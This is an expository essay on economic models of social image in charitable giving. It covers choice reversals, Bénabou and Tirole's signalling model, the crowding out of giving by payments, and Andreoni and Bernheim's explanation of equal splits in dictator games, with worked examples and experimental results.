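# Giving to Look Generous, and Refusing When It Costs Too Much: Models of Social Image and Choice

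## The behaviour to be explained: a small gift, then no gift

Social image is what other people believe about a person's character, when the person cares about that belief. Economists and decision theorists model it to work out how the wish to look generous changes what people choose. Charitable giving is the usual test case, because a gift costs the giver money and onlookers draw conclusions from it. The standard theory of preference cannot produce some of the behaviour to be explained, even though that behaviour seems natural to anyone who has avoided a collection tin.

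Suppose a university writes to a graduate and asks for $10. The graduate can give nothing (n) or make the small gift (s), and sends the $10. If the letter had also invited a large gift (l) of $100, the same graduate would have sent nothing. This is a choice reversal, because adding the large gift changes the graduate's choice between the small gift and no gift. *A Model of Justification* (Ridout, 2020) uses the example as a stylised version of what Berger and Smith found in 1997 with university fundraising letters.

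### Why no fixed ranking fits

A menu is the set of options a person can choose from on one occasion. The graduate's two menus are {n, s} and {n, s, l}. In the standard theory, a preference is a ranking of options from best to worst that stays the same across menus, and a person chooses the highest-ranked option available. Such choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). It implies that, ties aside, someone who chooses a over b from one menu does not choose b from another menu that also contains a.

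The graduate breaks this rule. Choosing s from {n, s} means that s ranks above n. Choosing n from {n, s, l} means that n ranks above everything else there, including s. No ranking can put each of two options above the other. Three options allow only six strict rankings, so it is easy to check them all:

| Ranking, best to worst | Choice from {n, s} | Choice from {n, s, l} |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s, n, l | s | s |
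| s, l, n | s | s |
| l, s, n | s | l |
| n, s, l | n | n |
| n, l, s | n | n |
| l, n, s | n | l |

No row has s followed by n. A graduate who simply dislikes the idea of giving $100 is in the first row, and so ignores the new option and sends $10 as before. Ties don't help much either. A graduate exactly indifferent between n and s might choose differently on different days, but cutting the small gift to $9 would then lead the graduate to choose it from both menus.

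By the standards of formal choice theory, this is a mild violation of the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). *Choice by Rejection* (2021) classifies violations by how often the choice between two options switches as the menu grows. WARP permits no switches, but the graduate's single switch is allowed by a weaker axiom that permits one.

Researchers would have trouble observing this switch in one person, though, because a graduate who sent $10 last week might send it again this week just to look consistent. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (Ridout 2021) raises this worry about any experiment that gives the same subject several menus when some subjects have preferences they would rather hide. Researchers can instead send the two letters to different people and compare the shares who refuse. They would then check Regularity, the property that adding an option to a menu cannot raise the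 probability that people choose an option already there. Regularity holds for any group of people with fixed rankings, however varied. In this case, everyone who refuses the longer letter ranks n above s, and so would have refused the shorter one too. If 40 percent refuse the short letter and 50 percent of a comparable group refuse the long one, no mixture of the six rows above will fit.

Some people violate Regularity when they give. Hashidate and Yoshihara discuss an experiment by Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu in *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2023, revised November 2026). In it, 104 people chose the probabilities with which they would divide $10 in various ways, and 42 percent violated Regularity. That is good evidence that the menu matters to many givers, but it does not establish the graduate's reversal, because a violation can go either way. Hashidate and Yoshihara predict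 the opposite of that reversal. In their worked example, a person who can keep all $10 or split it equally keeps it with probability 0.715 and splits it with probability 0.285. When giving everything away is also an option, the probability of an equal split rises to 0.322 and that of keeping everything falls to 0.483. The very generous option pushes people towards the compromise in this example, but it pushed the graduate away from it. A theory of giving has to explain the direction of the menu's effect as well as why there is one.

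### Altruism and warm glow

Much of the experimental evidence on giving comes from the dictator game. An experimenter gives one person, the dictator, a sum of money, and the dictator divides it with a recipient who has no say. In the standard version they interact once and anonymously, so no one can reward or punish the dictator afterwards. Someone who cared only about money would keep all of it. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2023), a review of the field, puts the average transfer at around 20 percent. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of 129 papers and found an average of 28 percent, with 36 percent of dictators giving nothing and 17 percent giving exactly half.

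The simplest explanation for the gifts is altruism, meaning that the dictator cares how much the other person has. When the recipient is a charity, economists write the altruist's utility as U(x, Y), where x is the money the donor keeps and Y is the total the charity receives from everybody. If only the total matters, the donor doesn't care whose money it is, so if the government taxes her one dollar and gives it to the charity, she should give one dollar less herself. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, adds a warm glow, the satisfaction donors get from the act of giving itself. Utility becomes U(x, Y, g), where g is the donor's own gift. Gifts then fall by less than the tax, which fits the evidence better.

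Both ideas explain why people give, but neither explains the reversal. If other people's gifts are fixed, the graduate's choice determines what she keeps, what the university receives and how much of it came from her, so each of the three options has a single value to her. For example, suppose a gift of g dollars brings a warm glow worth 5√g dollars. The small gift costs $10 and brings a glow worth about $15.80, a net gain of $5.80. The large gift costs $100 and brings a glow worth $50, a net loss of $50. Giving nothing has a net value of zero. She therefore sends $10 in response to either the short letter or the long one. No other formula would explain the reversal either, because adding an option to the letter doesn't change the values of the existing options.

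Andreoni's list of possible motives for giving included guilt and social pressure, but his utility function captures them only through the size of the gift. In his model, giving $10 must therefore feel the same whether or not the donor has just turned down a request for $100.

The other available options seem to affect giving in the dictator game too. Some experimenters have let dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it. In his meta-study, Engel found no statistically significant effect of this option, but Zhang and Ortmann re-examined the study in 2014 and found that the option lowers giving. A fixed ranking can explain the part of the fall that could come from people who always wanted to take but previously could not, but not why a dictator who used to give $2 would give nothing once taking is possible.

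### What a menu can change

Choices like the graduate's need not be foolish. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's aims or norms. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) examines one of his examples, in which a guest takes an apple when the basket holds two but politely leaves the last one. Good manners are enough to explain these choices, which violate WARP.

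Bossert and Suzumura handle such cases with a list of prohibitions, each specifying an option that a norm forbids anyone to choose from a particular menu. People then choose the highest-ranked option that is not forbidden. Formally, this works for the graduate. If she ranks the options s, n, l and the norm forbids the small gift whenever the large one is available, she makes both of the observed choices. But a norm that forbids giving $10 and permits giving nothing is peculiar, and we still need to explain why she would follow it.

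Sen's other example is closer to the donation case. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine. This is the same reversal, with staying home as n, tea as s and cocaine as l. The longer menu reveals something about the host that makes tea there less appealing. A fundraising letter could work the same way. A graduate who sees a suggestion of $100 may conclude that the university is rich or greedy, or that other graduates give so much that her $10 hardly matters. The last conclusion would discourage even a pure altruist from giving.

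So information could also explain the graduate's behaviour, and a single pair of choices can fit both that explanation and social image. Changing the audience should distinguish them. If she has learned something about the university, she should refuse the longer letter even when nobody will know what she did, whereas privacy should make a difference if she is worried about how she looks.

### Looking generous

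Self-image is what a person believes about their own character, when they care about that belief. It complicates the test because people cannot escape their own judgment by leaving the room. Fehr and Charness describe one explanation of how giving could raise people's opinion of themselves even though they know their motives at the time. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so a gift today can later serve as evidence about their character, once they have forgotten their reasons.

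In these models, shame is the cost of being seen to choose an option that falls short of the best one available according to a norm, meaning the person's ranking of options by how right they are rather than by how much the person likes them. Guilt is the private counterpart, which a person can feel with no witnesses. Someone who secretly avoids an awkward request is therefore spared the shame but may still feel guilty. Economists also write about "guilt aversion", a different concept that refers to a dislike of letting down another person's expectations.

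An audience's effect on generosity is well documented. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Rege and Telle in which members of a group decided privately how much of their money to put in an envelope for a common fund. In one condition the envelopes stayed sealed. In the other, each person had to open the envelope in front of the group, count the money and write the amount on a blackboard. People contributed an average of 34 percent of their money in the first condition and 68 percent in the second. But people still gave when the envelopes stayed sealed, and they also give in anonymous dictator games, where giving can do little for their social image. Social image therefore seems to add to altruism and warm glow rather than replace them.

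The remaining idea is pooling, which means acting the same way as people of another type, so that an observer cannot tell the types apart. For example, suppose an office collects money for a colleague who is leaving, and the people who like her give $5 each. A man who can't stand her also gives $5, so no one can tell how he feels. He has pooled with her friends at a price of $5. If her friends start giving $50 each, he has to give $50 too or stand out.

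In Ridout's informal explanation of the reversal, the donor does not want to donate at all but likes looking generous. When only a small gift is possible, generous people make it, and he can cheaply do the same. Once a large gift is possible, matching them becomes too expensive, so he keeps his money and, in Ridout's words, "accepts looking like a cheapskate".

Suppose, for illustration, that the donor values a reputation for generosity at $25 and gets no pleasure from giving. With the short letter, giving $10 earns him the reputation, for a net gain of $15, so he gives. With the longer letter, suppose that generous people all give $100 instead. Matching them would cost him $75 more than the reputation is worth to him. If a $10 gift now marks him as someone who declined to give $100, it still costs him $10 but earns him no reputation, so he does best to give nothing.

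Suppose onlookers still thought fairly well of a person who gave $10 when he could have given $100, and that their good opinion was worth $12 to him. He would keep giving $10. The high price of looking very generous is therefore not enough to explain why he stops giving. The small gift must also lose most of its value as evidence of generosity, and the informal story does not explain how much credit observers would still give him for it, or why.

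The formal accounts differ. In the signalling account, observers infer what sort of person would make each gift from a given menu, and the giver weighs the resulting reputation against the money. In models of shame, the best available option according to the norm sets a standard, and a person suffers shame for visibly falling short of it, so observers need not make such inferences. In a third approach, people get a bonus for choosing their aspiration, the option they think they should choose from that menu, and no part of it for choosing anything else. In Ridout's formal model, people choose whatever they like best among the options for which they have a justification, meaning a preference ranking that a good and reasonable person might hold. This model cannot accommodate her informal explanation.

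## Image as what observers infer from a gift

The informal explanation of the reversal leaves open how much credit a donor gets for sending $10 when he could have sent $100. In a signalling model, a donor's social image is what observers believe about him after seeing the gift, so the credit depends on who else sends $10. A $10 gift is a sign of generosity if generous people send that amount, but a sign of the opposite if they have all moved up to $100.

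This view is attractive because it doesn't require the donor's tastes to change with the menu, or a separate rule about when people feel ashamed. He can have one fixed ranking of combinations of money and reputation and still choose differently from the longer letter, because giving $10 no longer earns him the same reputation.

Some everyday facts also support this view. Bénabou and Tirole (2006) note in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* that anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1 percent of donations, although they bring the same tax deduction as other gifts. They also cite Patricia Funk's study of postal voting in Switzerland. Voting by post took less effort, but neighbours could no longer see who had voted. Overall turnout did not rise, and in small communes it fell. People who vote out of duty or interest in the result should vote more when voting gets easier, so the fall suggests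 that some villagers had been voting to be seen.

### What the giver weighs

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, each person chooses an amount a of some good deed, such as hours volunteered or dollars given, to maximise

(v + wy)a − C(a) + μE(v | a, y) − νE(w | a, y).

Here v is how much the person values contributing for its own sake, or generosity for short, and w is how much the person values money. The reward for each unit of the deed is y, which is often zero, and C(a) is the cost of the deed. The last two terms represent the person's image. E(v | a, y) is observers' average estimate of the person's generosity after seeing the deed and the reward, and E(w | a, y) is their average estimate of how much the person values money. The weight μ measures how much the person wants to look generous, and ν measures how much the person wants to avoid looking greedy. Both weights are larger when more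 people will hear about the deed or remember it for longer.

Only the person knows v and w. Observers have to infer them from what the person does, and a large contribution could come from generosity, a liking for the reward or a wish to impress.

Altruism and Andreoni's warm glow both belong in v. They depend on the gift and what it achieves, whereas the image terms depend on what other people would have done in the same position. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people who talk about a warm glow may usually mean image. The equation also covers someone who judges himself by his own past conduct.

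### Honour and stigma

The model is easiest to follow when people can only give or refuse, everyone values money equally, and only generosity varies. Giving costs c and brings a payment of y. More generous people get more out of giving, so there is a cutoff type v\* who is indifferent. Everyone above the cutoff gives and everyone below it refuses. Observers who see a gift therefore estimate the person's generosity at G, the average among people above the cutoff. If they see a refusal, they estimate it at R, the average among people below. The cutoff solves

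v\* + μ(G − R) = c − y.

The gap between G and R is made up of honour, which is how much more generous the average giver is than the population average, and stigma, which is how far the average refuser falls below that average. Someone who gives gains the honour and avoids the stigma, so both count in favour of giving.

For example, suppose that people's generosity is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each point adds a dollar's worth of satisfaction from giving. Giving costs $60, and givers receive no payment. If nobody cared about image, the 40 percent of people above 60 would give. Now suppose that everyone values each point of generosity observers attribute to them at 40 cents. The cutoff falls to 40, and 60 percent give. The average giver is at 70 and the average refuser at 20, so giving raises observers' estimate by 50 points, which is worth $20. A person at 45 gets $15 less satisfaction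 from the gift than it costs him, but he gives because the $20 gain in reputation is larger than that loss.

Honour and stigma need not be equal. In this example the population average is 50, so honour is 20 points and stigma is 30. If giving became so cheap that 90 percent of people did it, honour would shrink to 5 points and stigma would grow to 45. Donors would then give mainly to avoid looking like one of the few who don't.

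Stigma also depends on whether observers know that the person had a chance to give. Suppose half the population never receives the request, and observers cannot tell who did. With the cutoff still at 40, most people who have not given were never asked, so the average generosity of all non-givers is about 41 instead of 20. Stigma drops from 30 points to about 9, so some people who used to give will now refuse. Bénabou and Tirole show that honour shrinks similarly when observers suspect that some givers had no choice.

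### When one person's giving affects another's

If generosity is spread evenly across a 100-point scale, givers are on average 50 points more generous than refusers, wherever the cutoff between them falls. One person's decision therefore doesn't change the pressure on anyone else, though this generally isn't true when generosity is spread unevenly.

Suppose most people are fairly generous and a few are very mean. As more people give, the refusers become a smaller and meaner group. The stigma of refusing grows faster than the honour of giving fades, so each additional giver makes refusing more embarrassing for everyone else. Economists call such choices strategic complements. If most people are instead ordinary and a few are extremely generous, each ordinary person who gives makes giving less impressive. Honour then fades faster than stigma grows, so giving by some people makes others less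 likely to give, and the choices are called strategic substitutes.

Strong complements can leave a population with two possible norms, so that the same people, with the same tastes, might all give or all refuse. In one of Bénabou and Tirole's examples, generosity runs from 0 to 1, and the number of people at each level is proportional to the level, so the average is 2/3. Suppose giving costs 5 and the weight on image is 9. If everyone gives, observers will assume that anyone who refuses is the least generous type, at 0. Anyone who refused would therefore lose 9 × 2/3 = 6 in reputation, more than the cost of giving, so even someone with no generosity gives. If nobody gives, observers will assume that a lone giver is the most generous type, at 1, which improves his reputation by only 9 × 1/3 = 3. Even the most generous person, who gets another 1 from the gift itself, would gain only 4, which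 is less than the cost, so he refuses too.

Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, show that the social pressure to do a good deed depends on how common the deed is. When most people are moderately generous and few are at either extreme, givers and refusers differ most in average generosity if nearly everyone or nearly no one gives. Bénabou and Tirole call a deed "respectable" if only the worst people fail to do it, such as refraining from serious crime, and "admirable" if only the best people do it, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. Observers learn little from deeds that about half the population does. On this account, a charity appeal that half the office answers puts less pressure on each person than one that nearly everyone answers.

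The theory has had some success outside charity. Bénabou and Tirole discuss a study by Besley, Jensen and Persson of local taxes in England and Wales, where about 97 percent of people paid before 1990. From 1990 to 1993 the government replaced the property tax with a very unpopular poll tax, and evasion rose to about 15 percent. After property-based taxation returned, evasion fell slowly and was still above its old level in 2009. Complements would produce this slow decline, since not paying carries less stigma once many respectable people have done it. But people may also have learned in those years that councils rarely caught evaders, which would slow the recovery even if no one cared about their image.

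### Why payment can reduce giving

If people differ only in generosity, and there is only one possible norm, a payment always increases the number of people who give. It lowers the level of generosity above which people give, and although reputations also change, they cannot change enough to reverse the effect. A payment can reduce giving overall only if people differ in at least one other respect.

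Suppose people differ in how much they value money as well as in how generous they are. When someone volunteers without pay, observers can attribute it to generosity. Once the charity pays volunteers, some people come for the money, and observers can't tell which ones. The generous volunteers lose part of the reputation that had made their effort worthwhile, and some of them stop. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect.

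Bénabou and Tirole work out the size of the effect when generosity and love of money are independent and each follows a bell curve. If the cost of contributing a is ka²/2 and people care about looking generous but not about looking greedy, the average contribution is

(v̄ + w̄y)/k + μ/(1 + θ²y²),

where v̄ and w̄ are the population averages of v and w, and θ is the spread of w divided by the spread of v. The first term is the usual incentive, which rises with the payment. The second term is the part of giving that people do for their image, and it falls as the payment rises. It falls faster when θ is large, because observers then have more reason to suspect greed.

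With k = 1, v̄ = 4, w̄ = 1, μ = 15 and θ = 0.2, the average contribution is 19 when there is no payment. At a payment of 5, the usual incentive adds 5 but the image term falls from 15 to 7.5, so the average drops to 16.5. It is 17 at a payment of 10 and 20.5 at a payment of 15. A charity would therefore get more from these people by paying them very little or a lot than by paying a moderate amount.

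If people also dislike looking greedy, even a tiny payment for a good deed can do harm. It turns a deed that costs money, and so suggests that the person does not care much about money, into one that makes money and suggests the opposite.

Mellström and Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme, and their results fit this account fairly well. Without payment, 52 percent of women and 28 percent of men agreed. With a payment of about $7, the figure fell to 30 percent among women and rose to 37 percent among men, though the rise was not statistically significant. When people could pass the payment on to a cancer charity, 53 percent of women and 33 percent of men agreed. More women may have agreed with the charity option than with payment alone because it let them show that they had not come for the money. But to explain the difference between the sexes, Bénabou and Tirole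 have to assume that women care more than men about appearing compassionate.

Bénabou and Tirole (2005), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, the working-paper version of the 2006 article, show that a charity can't avoid the problem by paying people secretly if onlookers are sophisticated. Such onlookers can work out what a charity in that position would want to pay, and they judge the givers accordingly. The charity does best to announce a payment and stick to it.

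Publicity does less to encourage giving when some people care much more about their image than others, because observers give less credit for good deeds done in public if the person may just want applause. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, once deeds are very visible, the extra giving people do for their image grows only with the cube root of visibility, so making a deed eight times as visible only doubles that extra giving.

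In an experiment published in 2009, Ariely, Bracha and Meier tested how payment and publicity interact. They asked 161 Princeton undergraduates to press the X and Z keys in turn for up to five minutes, and the researchers donated money to a charity for each pair of presses. They gave one cent for each of the first 200 pairs, then less in steps, down to 0.01 cents for each pair above 1,200. They randomly assigned each student a charity, either the National Rifle Association (NRA) or the American Red Cross. They also randomly chose which students would earn the same amount for themselves as for the charity, and which would have to tell the others in the room at the end about their charity, their donation and any earnings.

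The average numbers of pairs for the Red Cross, which 92 percent of Princeton undergraduates viewed favourably, were:

| | No payment to the student | Payment to the student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private | 517 | 737 |
| Public | 900 | 814 |

Without payment, students worked much harder in public than in private. Payment raised effort by 220 pairs in private but did not raise it in public, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Fatigue doesn't explain why payment failed to raise effort in public, because half of the students working publicly for the Red Cross pressed fewer than 900 pairs. Another 26 students, whom the experimenters paid generously to press as fast as they could, averaged 1,290 pairs, and all pressed at least 900.

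This is good evidence that payment weakens the image motive, but not that it reduces giving, because the drop from 900 to 814 was small enough to be due to chance. The results for the NRA, which most of the students viewed unfavourably, also fit the image explanation less well. Students who cared about their image should have worked less hard for the NRA in public than in private, but they did not. Effort was low in both cases, and the experimenters suggest that participants felt obliged to do a minimum amount.

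The pattern was similar at a gym at MIT, where 151 people rode exercise bikes to raise a dollar a mile for charity. Paying the riders added about 0.56 miles to the average ride in a private room and nothing in full view of the gym. This evidence is weaker because the researchers offered payment only in the last weeks of the campaign instead of assigning it at random.

Social pressure can strengthen or weaken the effect of a payment, depending on the kind of deed. In *Laws and Norms*, Bénabou and Tirole show that payments and fines work especially well for respectable behaviour. A small fine for littering persuades some people to stop, which makes the remaining litterers look worse and persuades more people to stop. A payment for an admirable deed brings in more people, but this makes the deed less of a distinction, which cancels part of the payment's effect.

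They also argue that governments should subsidise visible good deeds less than invisible ones. In their model, observers' estimates of everyone's generosity must average out to the truth, so any reputation a donor gains is lost by the people who did not give. If a gift does $50 of good for other people and brings the donor a reputation worth $20, the ideal subsidy is therefore $30, assuming the government can raise the money without waste. By this reasoning, a donor whose name goes on a hospital wing should get a smaller tax deduction than one whose gift few people will notice.

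### The reversal with two types of people

The way observers reason in Bénabou and Tirole's model is enough to produce the choice reversal when a charity adds a larger gift to the menu, although they do not consider that case themselves. Suppose half of the population is generous and always gives the largest amount on offer. The other half are ordinary people, who dislike giving and lose the full amount of any gift, but value their image at 60 times the probability the observer assigns to their being generous. An ordinary person therefore gets a benefit of 60 if the observer is sure they are generous, and nothing if the observer recognises them as ordinary.

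The first menu offers a choice between no gift and a small gift of 20. The generous people give 20. If all the ordinary people do the same, an observer who sees a gift puts the chance that the giver is generous at one half. Giving then brings an ordinary person 30 in image and costs 20, for a net gain of 10. Refusing would bring zero, because generous people never refuse and the observer would know that the person refusing was ordinary. Everyone therefore gives, and this is the only possible outcome, because if fewer ordinary people gave, a gift would be even better evidence of generosity.

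If a large gift of 100 is added to the menu, the generous people all switch to it. Observers can then tell that anyone who gives 20 is ordinary, so an ordinary person who gives 20 gets no image in return. Imitating the generous people would cost him 100 for an image worth at most 60. He does better by refusing, which costs nothing and brings nothing. Adding the large gift therefore makes every ordinary person switch from giving 20 to giving nothing.

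Whether ordinary people give the large gift too depends on its size. If it is 30 or less, they all do, because it costs no more than the image is worth when everyone gives. If it is above 60, none of them do, because it costs more than the best possible image is worth. Between 30 and 60, some do and some don't. Suppose the large gift is 40. If every ordinary person gave it, the image would be worth 30, and some would stop giving it. If none did, the image would be worth 60, and some would start. In equilibrium, half of them give it, so two-thirds of the givers are generous and the image is worth 40, the same as the gift. For any large gift L between 30 and 60, the fraction of ordinary people who give it is 60/L − 1.

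| Largest gift on offer | Ordinary people who give it | Whole population refusing | Average gift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | all | 0% | 20 |
| 30 | all | 0% | 30 |
| 40 | half | 25% | 30 |
| 50 | one in five | 40% | 30 |
| 60 | none | 50% | 30 |
| 100 | none | 50% | 50 |

Refusals rise from zero to half of the population as the large gift grows. This violates Regularity, so no mixture of people with fixed rankings of the gifts themselves could produce it. The charity still raises more money in every row than it did with the small gift alone, so a fundraiser who looked only at the total would not notice the rise in refusals.

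The extra option makes the ordinary people worse off. Adding a large gift of 100 to the short menu reduces each person's net gain from 10 to nothing. An ordinary person would pay up to 10 to keep the large gift off the letter, even though he does not intend to make it.

### What the result depends on

The reversal in this example depends mostly on the assumption that generous people take the large gift. Suppose that a quarter of them still give 20 when 100 is on offer. A gift of 20 is then some evidence of generosity again, and half of the ordinary people keep giving it. If half or more of the generous people stay at 20, all of the ordinary people can stay there too, and the reversal disappears. In a signalling model, observers' inferences depend on which gifts generous people actually make, so an option that nobody chooses does not change what observers infer from the others. A request for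 $10,000 that no one takes seriously should therefore do little harm to a $10 appeal.

The observer must also know the menu of options. A neighbour who hears that the graduate gave $10 but not that the letter suggested $100 will think as well of her as before, so she has no reason to stop giving. An experimenter could test the theory by letting observers see the gift but not the options. If people still refused more often when the large gift was available, those observers' inferences could not be the reason.

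The example also simplifies by including only two types of people. Observers cannot think of a donor as moderately generous, so a gift of 20 from the long menu earns no more credit than a refusal. If there were also a middle type who preferred to give 20 even when 100 was available, a gift of 20 would earn partial credit, and some ordinary people might give 20 to get it. Whether a real appeal produces a reversal depends on how many people are of this middle type and how well observers think of them.

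When the large gift is 100, nobody gives 20 from the long menu, so observers can't learn from past cases what that gift means and have to imagine who would make it. The example assumes that generous people automatically give the largest amount, so only an ordinary person could give 20. If observers thought there was even a one-third chance that the giver was generous, the gift would bring an image worth 20 and cover its cost. Generous people who also weigh their image against their money, as they do in Andreoni and Bernheim's model of equal division, might well give less than the maximum. A theorist would then have to specify what observers believe about each gift that nobody makes.

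## Why many people give exactly half

Dictators in experiments rarely give more than half, whereas the example of the reversal assumed that generous people always give the largest amount on offer. Many dictators give exactly half even when they could keep slightly more, and gifts just below half are often rare. Equal splits are also less common when nobody can tell who gave what. In *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) explain these patterns by assuming that people care about fairness to different degrees and that they like to be seen as fair.

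### What the dictator weighs

If the total is 1 and the recipient gets x, the dictator's utility is

U(x, m, t) = F(1 − x, m) + tG(x − ½).

F is the dictator's satisfaction from the money he keeps, 1 − x, and from his social image, m, and it rises with both. G measures how fair the split is. It is highest at an equal split and falls smoothly on either side. The weight t is how much he cares about fairness, and only he knows its value. His image m is what observers believe t to be after seeing the gift, for example the average t of people who give that amount.

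In Bénabou and Tirole's model, someone who wants to look very generous can always give more. In this model, observers estimate how fair the dictator is, and a dictator who gives away 80 percent has not divided the money fairly.

A simple version of the model shows how it works. Suppose the dictator has $20 to divide, x is his gift in dollars, and his utility is

(20 − x) + 0.5m − t(10 − x)²/100.

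A dictator's t is the discomfort, in dollars, that he would feel if he kept everything. People's values of t are spread evenly from 0 to 20. Giving $5 cuts the discomfort to a quarter of t, and giving $10 removes it. Each point of fairness that observers attribute to him is worth 50 cents to him.

### Why a smooth taste for fairness is not enough

Suppose first that nobody cares about image. A dictator who is about to give $10 could give $9.90 and keep an extra ten cents. Even for the most fair-minded person, with t = 20, the discomfort is worth only a fifth of a cent. Everyone therefore gives less than $10. The same is true of any smooth G, because a smooth curve is flat at its peak, so giving slightly less than half adds almost no discomfort but still brings in money.

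In this example, a dictator who ignores his image gives 10 − 50/t dollars, or nothing if t is 5 or less. A quarter of dictators keep everything, the most fair-minded give $7.50, and the rest give amounts spread out in between, with no cluster at exactly half.

A model can produce equal splits if G has a kink, or sharp point, at its peak. If each dollar of departure from $10 caused discomfort worth t dollars, everyone with t above 1 would give exactly half. Andreoni and Bernheim regard such a kink as too convenient. That seems a little harsh, since people may well see any departure from an equal split as breaking a rule. But the kink does not explain why equal splits become more common when other people are watching.

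### Single crossing and its failure

Most signalling models rely on single crossing, which here would mean that fairer people always need less compensation to give more. They could then distinguish themselves from less fair people by giving more, however much the others gave.

The property holds below half. In the example, raising a gift from $4 to $5 costs a dollar but relieves some discomfort. A dictator with t = 5 needs extra image worth 45 cents to make the change worthwhile, while one with t = 8 needs only 12 cents. Above half, the order reverses, and the fairest dictators are the most reluctant to give more. Raising a gift from $10 to $11 costs a dollar and also makes the split less fair, so a dictator with t = 5 needs $1.05 and one with t = 20 needs $1.20.

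As a result, each dictator with a low value of t gives just enough to deter slightly less fair people from imitating him. A dictator with t = 0 gives nothing, one with t = 3.9 gives $3, and one with t = 5.6 gives $5, although all three would give little or nothing in private. Dictators with high values of t cannot stand out by giving more than $10, so they pool at that amount.

The dictator with t = 5.6 is indifferent between giving $5 and joining the pool of dictators who give $10. If he gives $5, he keeps $15, his image is worth $2.80, and he suffers $1.40 of discomfort, for a total of $16.40. If he gives $10, he keeps $10 and feels no discomfort. Observers can't distinguish him from the rest of the pool, whose average t is 12.8, so his image is worth $6.40 and the total is again $16.40. Anyone fairer than him prefers to give $10, and anyone less fair prefers a smaller gift. So 72 percent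 of dictators give half, and the other 28 percent give between nothing and $5.

Nobody gives between $5 and $10. Andreoni and Bernheim use a standard rule, the D1 criterion, to determine what observers would believe if they saw a gift that nobody makes. The rule attributes the gift to the type of person who would make it under the widest range of beliefs observers might form. In the example, that person has t = 5.6. Giving $9 instead of splitting equally would save a dictator $1 but reduce the value of his image from $6.40 to $2.80. Observers would draw the same conclusion from a gift of $12, so nobody gives more than half either.

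Laboratory tests have cast doubt on whether people generally reason the way the rule assumes. Andreoni and Bernheim suggest that the rule may work here because an equal split is such an obvious thing to expect.

### Who joins the pool

Joining the pool is expensive for someone who cares little about fairness, because he gives up money and gets little relief from discomfort in return. Whether he joins depends on how much he values his image. The example gives these results for different values:

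| Value of each point of image | Dictators who give half | Largest gift below half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | $7.50 |
| 25 cents | 23% | $9.35 |
| 50 cents | 72% | $5.00 |
| $1 | 100% | none |

At $1 a point, even a dictator with no concern for fairness is just willing to give half. Andreoni and Bernheim prove that, in general, the pool at half grows when image matters more, unless it already contains everyone or there was no pool to begin with. This fits the finding that anonymity makes equal splits less common. The pool also depends on having enough fair-minded people. If nobody in the 50-cent example had a t above about 12, dictators could all distinguish themselves with gifts below $10, and there would be no pool.

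The same preferences can produce the choice reversal, although Andreoni and Bernheim do not consider it. Suppose each point of image is worth 50 cents and the dictator can give only $0 or $5. Everyone gives $5, because someone who kept everything would look completely unconcerned with fairness. If dictators can also give $10, those with t above 5, who make up three-quarters of the total, give $10 instead, and the others keep everything.

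With the shorter menu, for instance, a dictator with t = 2 got $19.50 from giving $5, which was the $15 he kept plus $5 of image, minus 50 cents of discomfort. With the longer menu, observers who saw a $5 gift would put his t at 5, by the same rule as before, and he would get only $17. He does better by keeping everything, which brings him $19.25. The generous people here choose the $10 gift because it is worth its cost to them, so the reversal does not depend on assuming that they automatically give the maximum.

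### Hiding a selfish choice behind chance

Equal splits should become less common if a selfish dictator can blame chance for a small gift. Andreoni and Bernheim therefore extend the game so that, with probability p, chance sets the gift at a fixed low amount, x₀. Otherwise the dictator decides. Everyone knows p and x₀, but the recipient never learns whether chance or the dictator decided.

Suppose that in the 50-cent example, with any gift allowed, chance sets the gift to zero half of the time. A recipient who gets nothing then can't tell whether the dictator chose to give nothing or chance imposed it. Dictators whose gifts are set by chance have an average t of 10, the same as dictators overall. Some selfish dictators also choose to give nothing, which lowers observers' estimate of the average t behind a gift of zero to about 8.3. A dictator who keeps everything therefore gets an image worth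 about $4.15, compared with zero in the original game.

A dictator with t = 6 would have given half in the original game. Now he gets about $18.15 from keeping everything and $16.90 from giving half, so he keeps everything. In equilibrium, about 35 percent of dictators choose to give nothing, 62 percent give half, and a few give between $3 and $5. Dictators now form two pools, one at half and one at zero, the amount that chance sometimes imposes.

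If the imposed amount is $1 instead of zero, the lower pool moves to $1. A selfish dictator would rather keep the dollar, but giving nothing would now show that the choice was his. If he gives $1, the recipient can't tell whether he chose that amount or chance imposed it. As chance decides more often, a low gift becomes weaker evidence of selfishness, so the lower pool should grow and the pool at half should shrink.

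### The experiment

Andreoni and Bernheim tested these predictions in 2006 with 120 undergraduate volunteers from economics courses at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each pair of volunteers had $20 to divide. The low amount that chance could impose was $0 in 30 pairs and $1 in another 29. Each dictator made choices with p at 0, 25, 50 and 75 percent.

At the end, everyone in the room learned who the dictators and recipients were and how much each recipient got, but not whether chance had set the amount. Dictators made a choice only after learning that it would count.

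In a pilot, people whom chance was likely to favour had tried to compensate by giving more when the decision was theirs. To discourage this, the researchers made chance as likely to impose a $0 gift as a $20 gift, and a $1 gift as likely as a $19 gift. This does not change the model's predictions.

The shares choosing the main amounts were:

| Low amount chance could impose | Probability that chance decided | Gave $0 | Gave $1 | Gave $10 |
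| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 0% | 30% | 0% | 57% |
| $1 | 0% | 17% | 3% | 69% |
| $1 | 75% | 10% | 48% | 34% |

When chance could impose $0, equal splits became less common and selfish choices more common as p increased. *Reputation*, an online teaching text that discusses the experiment, reports that a slim majority of dictators gave nothing when p was 25 percent, and that most gave nothing at 50 and 75 percent. No one in this group ever gave $1.

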